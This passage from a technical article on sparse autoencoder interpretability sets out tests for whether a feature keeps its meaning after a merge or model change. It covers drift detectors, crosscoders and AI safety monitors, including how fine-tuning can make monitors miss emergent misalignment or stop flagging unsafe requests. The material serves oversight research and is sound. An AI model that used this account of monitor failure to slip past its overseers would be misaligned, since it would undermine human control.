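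A few inputs are weak evidence that A implies B. If B was active on all 20 inputs where A was active, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 such inputs without an exception.

Implications can also be accidental. A feature that is active almost everywhere is implied by nearly every other feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes accidental links of this kind between features that were active together but whose directions had little in common. It filters them out by also requiring the general feature to help reconstruct the specific one.

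In a ReLU dictionary of 16,384 features, a merge changes only the implications that involve the merged feature, about 33,000 of the 268 million ordered pairs. In a TopK dictionary, or after a change to the model, any pair could change, so it is more practical to test the rules that overseers use than to list every pair.

### Effect

The effect test repeats one intervention on the same prompts, such as setting the feature to zero. Let δ be the change in the output when the old version is set to zero, and δ′ the change for the new version. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* measures the difference as

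ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair of features passes if ε is at most 0.25. A new version that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much scores exactly 0.25 and just passes, so a user who depends on the strength of an intervention might want a stricter limit.

The experimenter subtracted only the feature's own contribution, so reconstruction error couldn't swamp the result. It probably did in the pruning experiment by Borobia and colleagues. Of 2,560 pairs matched across random seeds, 12%, 41% and 70% passed in three settings. When the experimenter shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

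Running the rest of the model for every feature is expensive. A cheaper version compares what the two features add at the layer itself. If both decoder directions have length 1, the error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' values across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the new feature's values divided by that of the old one's. For c = ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.38, so two fairly high similarities can still add up to a failure. Using the same limit of 0.25, this rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs. A rule based on encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for up to 86.

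Comparing vectors at the layer takes less computation than comparing effects at the output, but can't replace it entirely. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images. The layer comparison also fails if someone has rotated the model's activation space, because the two vectors are then no longer comparable. In a language model, one can still compare how each intervention changes next-token probabilities.

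An effect test does not check whether a feature's name still fits. The experimenter also wanted to know whether features that passed the test would keep their names, but too few features had names in the available annotations to tell.

### Label

In the label test, judges describe the new version of the feature from one set of examples. They aren't shown the old label, because people who know it may look for examples that confirm it. Other judges then use the description to predict which inputs in a second set activate the feature.

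*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* provides a workable design in which two language models each write descriptions of features and test the other's. The examples used to write the descriptions come from different articles than the examples used to test them. Each test uses up to 50 examples that activate the feature, 50 random examples that don't, and 50 that activate a similar feature instead.

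Three scores help detect a change of meaning: the old label on the old version of the feature, the old label on the new version, and the new label on the new version. If the second score is much lower than the first, the old label no longer fits. In that case, a high third score means that the new label describes the feature well, and a low one suggests that the feature no longer has a clear meaning.

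The scores are comparable only if the scoring procedure stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. If an engineer also switches to a newer judge model between versions, a drop in the score may have nothing to do with the feature.

On some test sets, predictions can score well without using the label. In one experiment in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), each test passage was four snippets stitched together, and activation peaked at the centre of each snippet. Guessing those positions without any label scored 0.496, while the scorer under test got 0.476. A simple way to check for this problem is to shuffle the labels between features. In a separate detection test, shuffling lowered the scorer's accuracy from 80% to 50%, which is chance level, so that result did depend on the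 labels.

Yes-or-no predictions also miss changes in strength, which Zhang and Wang's ranking test can detect. A label test can't reveal that a description omits a subconcept if the sample contains no examples of that subconcept.

### Why drift detectors are not enough

Automatic detectors of concept drift already exist for classifiers that run on streams of data. Most follow a classifier's errors over time. DDM, for example, signals drift when the error rate rises significantly, and ADWIN compares the averages of older and newer data. To use one on a feature, someone would have to keep judging whether the feature's activations fit its label.

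A drift detector's performance also depends on the classifier it is used with and the type of drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on one stream with three classifiers. DDM scored best of the three detectors with one classifier and worst with another. In their main benchmark of ten detectors on 16 streams, gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift.

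Judgments are expensive, so some detectors use only the inputs. They can detect a change in P(X), the distribution of the texts, but not a change in P(Y | X), the correct answer for a given text, unless the texts change too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) state this limit. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) says that detectors without labels are also prone to false alarms, because noise is hard to distinguish from a real change.

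A detector that monitors input texts can raise false alarms and miss real changes in a feature's meaning. If users start writing more crime fiction, it may raise an alarm even though feature 412 responds to exactly the same things as before. If an engineer merges 412 with 977, the texts stay the same, so the detector misses the change. A detector that tracked the feature's activation rate would detect this merge, but not an edit that left the rate unchanged.

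Large movements in a model's activations are not reliable warning signs either. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took seven directions from the original model, each for a trait such as honesty or power-seeking. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each of these fixed directions. In two Llama runs, the activations had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

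A monitor that used all seven directions did much better, missing 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues trained it on checkpoints whose behaviour they had measured, so it learned which movements predicted dangerous behaviour. Its accuracy doesn't show that the "honesty" direction still meant honesty after fine-tuning.

Drift detectors are most useful when the timing of a change is unknown, but an engineer who merges two features knows when the change happens and can directly compare the features before and after the merge.

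### Crosscoders

When the model itself changes, a *crosscoder* can compare the two versions. It is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single value fⱼ for a given input but a separate decoder direction for each model:

rebuilt activation of model A = Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ + constant

rebuilt activation of model B = Σ fⱼdⱼᴮ + constant

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. They found that it is often wrong to conclude that a concept is new in the chat version because its feature's direction has a substantial length there and a length near zero in the original model.

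The problem comes from the L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its value times the combined length of its two directions. One resulting error is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature with value 1 should contribute a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the original, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. If the crosscoder gives the original model's direction a length b, the cost is

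(0.1 − b)² + 0.3b

This is lowest at b = 0. The chat direction shrinks only from 1 to 0.85, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though both models have it.

The other error is *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2f. Two separate features, one for the original model and one for the chat model, each with one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2f if they are active on the same inputs. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the two separate features instead, a concept that both models have looks like one that disappeared and one that is new.

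To find such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly new feature explains two parts of the original model's activations, the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. If the feature explains the missed part, shrinkage has hidden it. If it explains the reconstructed part, other features represent it instead. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model were not specific to that model.

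The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active across a batch. Training no longer pushes short directions to zero, and a decoupled pair counts as two features toward the limit, where a shared feature counts as one. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model were actually specific to it.

An intervention supports this. The researchers took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model, added their contributions to the original model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the half that looked most specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions on the first nine tokens tested, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, that half did no better than the other. BatchTopK sorted the features more accurately, but it didn't capture more of the difference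 between the models, since both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap when all features were used.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and treat features as shared when they are not. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training to reconstruct both models favours shared features, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard method overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. A label that fits a feature in one model may therefore not fit it in the other, even if the crosscoder classes the feature as shared.

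A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is the most serious one for detecting silent changes of meaning. Each feature has only one value per input, shared by both models, so it can't have a different extension in each model. A crosscoder can help identify which features to examine after a model changes, but the extension test is still needed to determine what happened to them.

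### Deciding in advance what must survive

Two designs from 2026 are meant to limit changes of meaning before they happen. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) describes the first, which adds a term to SAE training to preserve information that people may want to read out. The term is needed because two reconstructions with the same squared error can lose different information. "Decoder" in the title means a linear probe fitted to the activations, not the SAE's own decoder.

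For a quantity y, such as whether each text is in French, the method fits one probe to the original activations X and another to the reconstruction X̂. The loss of information about y is

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

where K_X y stands for the first probe's predictions and K_X̂ y for the second's. Training averages this over many random choices of y, or over a chosen family of quantities that someone wants to protect. In a test with synthetic data, protecting a chosen family reduced the loss for it by 25%, with no measurable cost in reconstruction.

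On GPT-2, protecting random quantities reduced the average loss by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of runs, and reconstruction was as good as before. However, some quantities became harder to read out. The new SAEs also did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse on a task that requires the model to work out which person a sentence refers to. Probes limited to five features also did slightly worse in a test on another model.

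This is not enough to keep a dictionary's labels accurate. The method fits a new probe after compression, so an old probe may fail even when the loss is zero. Rotating all the activations, for example, would change every direction but leave the loss at zero. For this reason, Deshpande keeps the ordinary reconstruction error in the training objective, but neither term requires feature 412 to stay active on the same inputs.

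The second design changes the monitor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example inputs, called *anchors*. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of how many numbers the model's activations contain. Rotating the activations of the inputs and anchors together doesn't change the angles. The main version joins the activations from several layers before measuring the angles.

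The researchers trained monitors for unsafe requests and kept them fixed while they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse such requests:

| Model | Loss of AUC, ordinary probes | Loss of AUC, anchors with several layers | Loss of AUC, anchors with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.0–9.8 points | 3.3–4.2 points | 4.0–7.4 points |
| 7B | 4.8–8.1 points | 0.1–1.2 points | 6.5–13.0 points |

It is less clear why the results improved. On the larger model, anchors measured at one layer were mostly worse than ordinary probes, so part of the benefit may come from combining layers. The angles in the table also compare new activations with the anchors' old ones, so the argument about rotation doesn't strictly apply. If rotation were the main problem, recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have helped, but it made little difference to the multi-layer version or made it worse.

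Anchors can also be used to transfer a monitor to a different model, with mixed results. Monitors that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an average AUC of 0.78 on models similar to those used in development, but only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79, so the information was present in the model but the transferred monitor didn't detect it. Monitors designed to keep working after a change therefore still need to be tested once the change is made.

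### A procedure for one merge

The five tests can be combined into a procedure for deciding on a single merge:

1. Record both features' weights, thresholds, labels and activations on the reference inputs, along with the versions of the model and dictionary. List who relies on each label, and set the limits for passing before running any test.
2. Build the merged feature in a copy of the dictionary and run the tests against each old feature separately.
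3. Accept the merge only for uses whose tests it passes. Keep the old feature for the others.
4. Give the merged feature an identifier that no feature has had before, and link the old identifiers to it with the reason for the change.

In the invented merge of features 412 and 977, suppose a monitor uses feature 412 and requires a precision of at least 80%. The merge fails the extension test because the old label's precision falls from 90% to 9%. Judging ten random activations of each version would nearly always reveal a fall this large.

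The intension test shows that the merged feature depends on both old encoder rows. The relations test may show that an implication has been lost. For example, if feature 412 was active only in text written by the assistant, and users wrote the stories, an alarm no longer implies that the assistant wrote the text.

For the effect, assume that the two decoder directions d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular with length 1, that all activations are equally strong, and that the merged direction is 0.1d₁ + 0.9d₂, which minimises the reconstruction error. Setting the merged feature to zero differs from setting 412 to zero by a squared distance of 1.62 on each of 412's 200 tokens. On each of the other 1,800, the squared distance is 0.82. The error at the layer is therefore

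(200 × 1.62 + 1,800 × 0.82) / 200 = 9

This is 36 times the limit of 0.25. But the same calculation gives 0.11 for feature 977 and 0.18 for removing both old features together, and both pass. If 977's label was always right, it still fits at least 90% of the merged feature's activations. An engineer who tested the merge only against 977, the more common feature, or only against the pair as a whole would probably accept it.

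In the label test, judges who saw 20 random activations would see about two from 412 on average, and about one time in eight they would see none. They might well write "a story character lies". A larger sample should lead them to a broader label, such as "someone says something false".

The merge therefore fails for the monitor, which should keep using feature 412's original weights under the original number. The merge may be acceptable for readers who only want to know whether a text involves falsehood. They can use the merged feature under a new number and label, with a link from 977, much as medical vocabularies link a retired concept to its replacement.

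Researchers have tried most of the individual tests on real dictionaries, but usually for another purpose:

| Part of the procedure | Tried on real dictionaries | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Chopra compared feature values before and after fine-tuning | Judging precision before and after a merge |
| Intension | Leask and colleagues compared decoder directions between dictionaries | Limits for accepting a merge |
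| Relations | Grandien and colleagues measured implications between features | Counting implications gained and lost |
| Effect | *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared matched features in vision models | Comparing a merged feature with each old one |
| Label | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had two models test each other's labels | Comparing old and new labels after a merge |
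| Identifier | – | A new number with links from the old ones |

Leask and colleagues came close to testing the whole procedure when they swapped groups of related features between two dictionaries. However, they judged the swaps by reconstruction error rather than by whether the labels still fit. Girrbach and Akata did test the labels of merged features, but only for the finished topics, not after each merge. The pass thresholds are the least settled part of the procedure, because a precision of 80% may be fine for browsing a dictionary and far too low for deciding whether to release a model.
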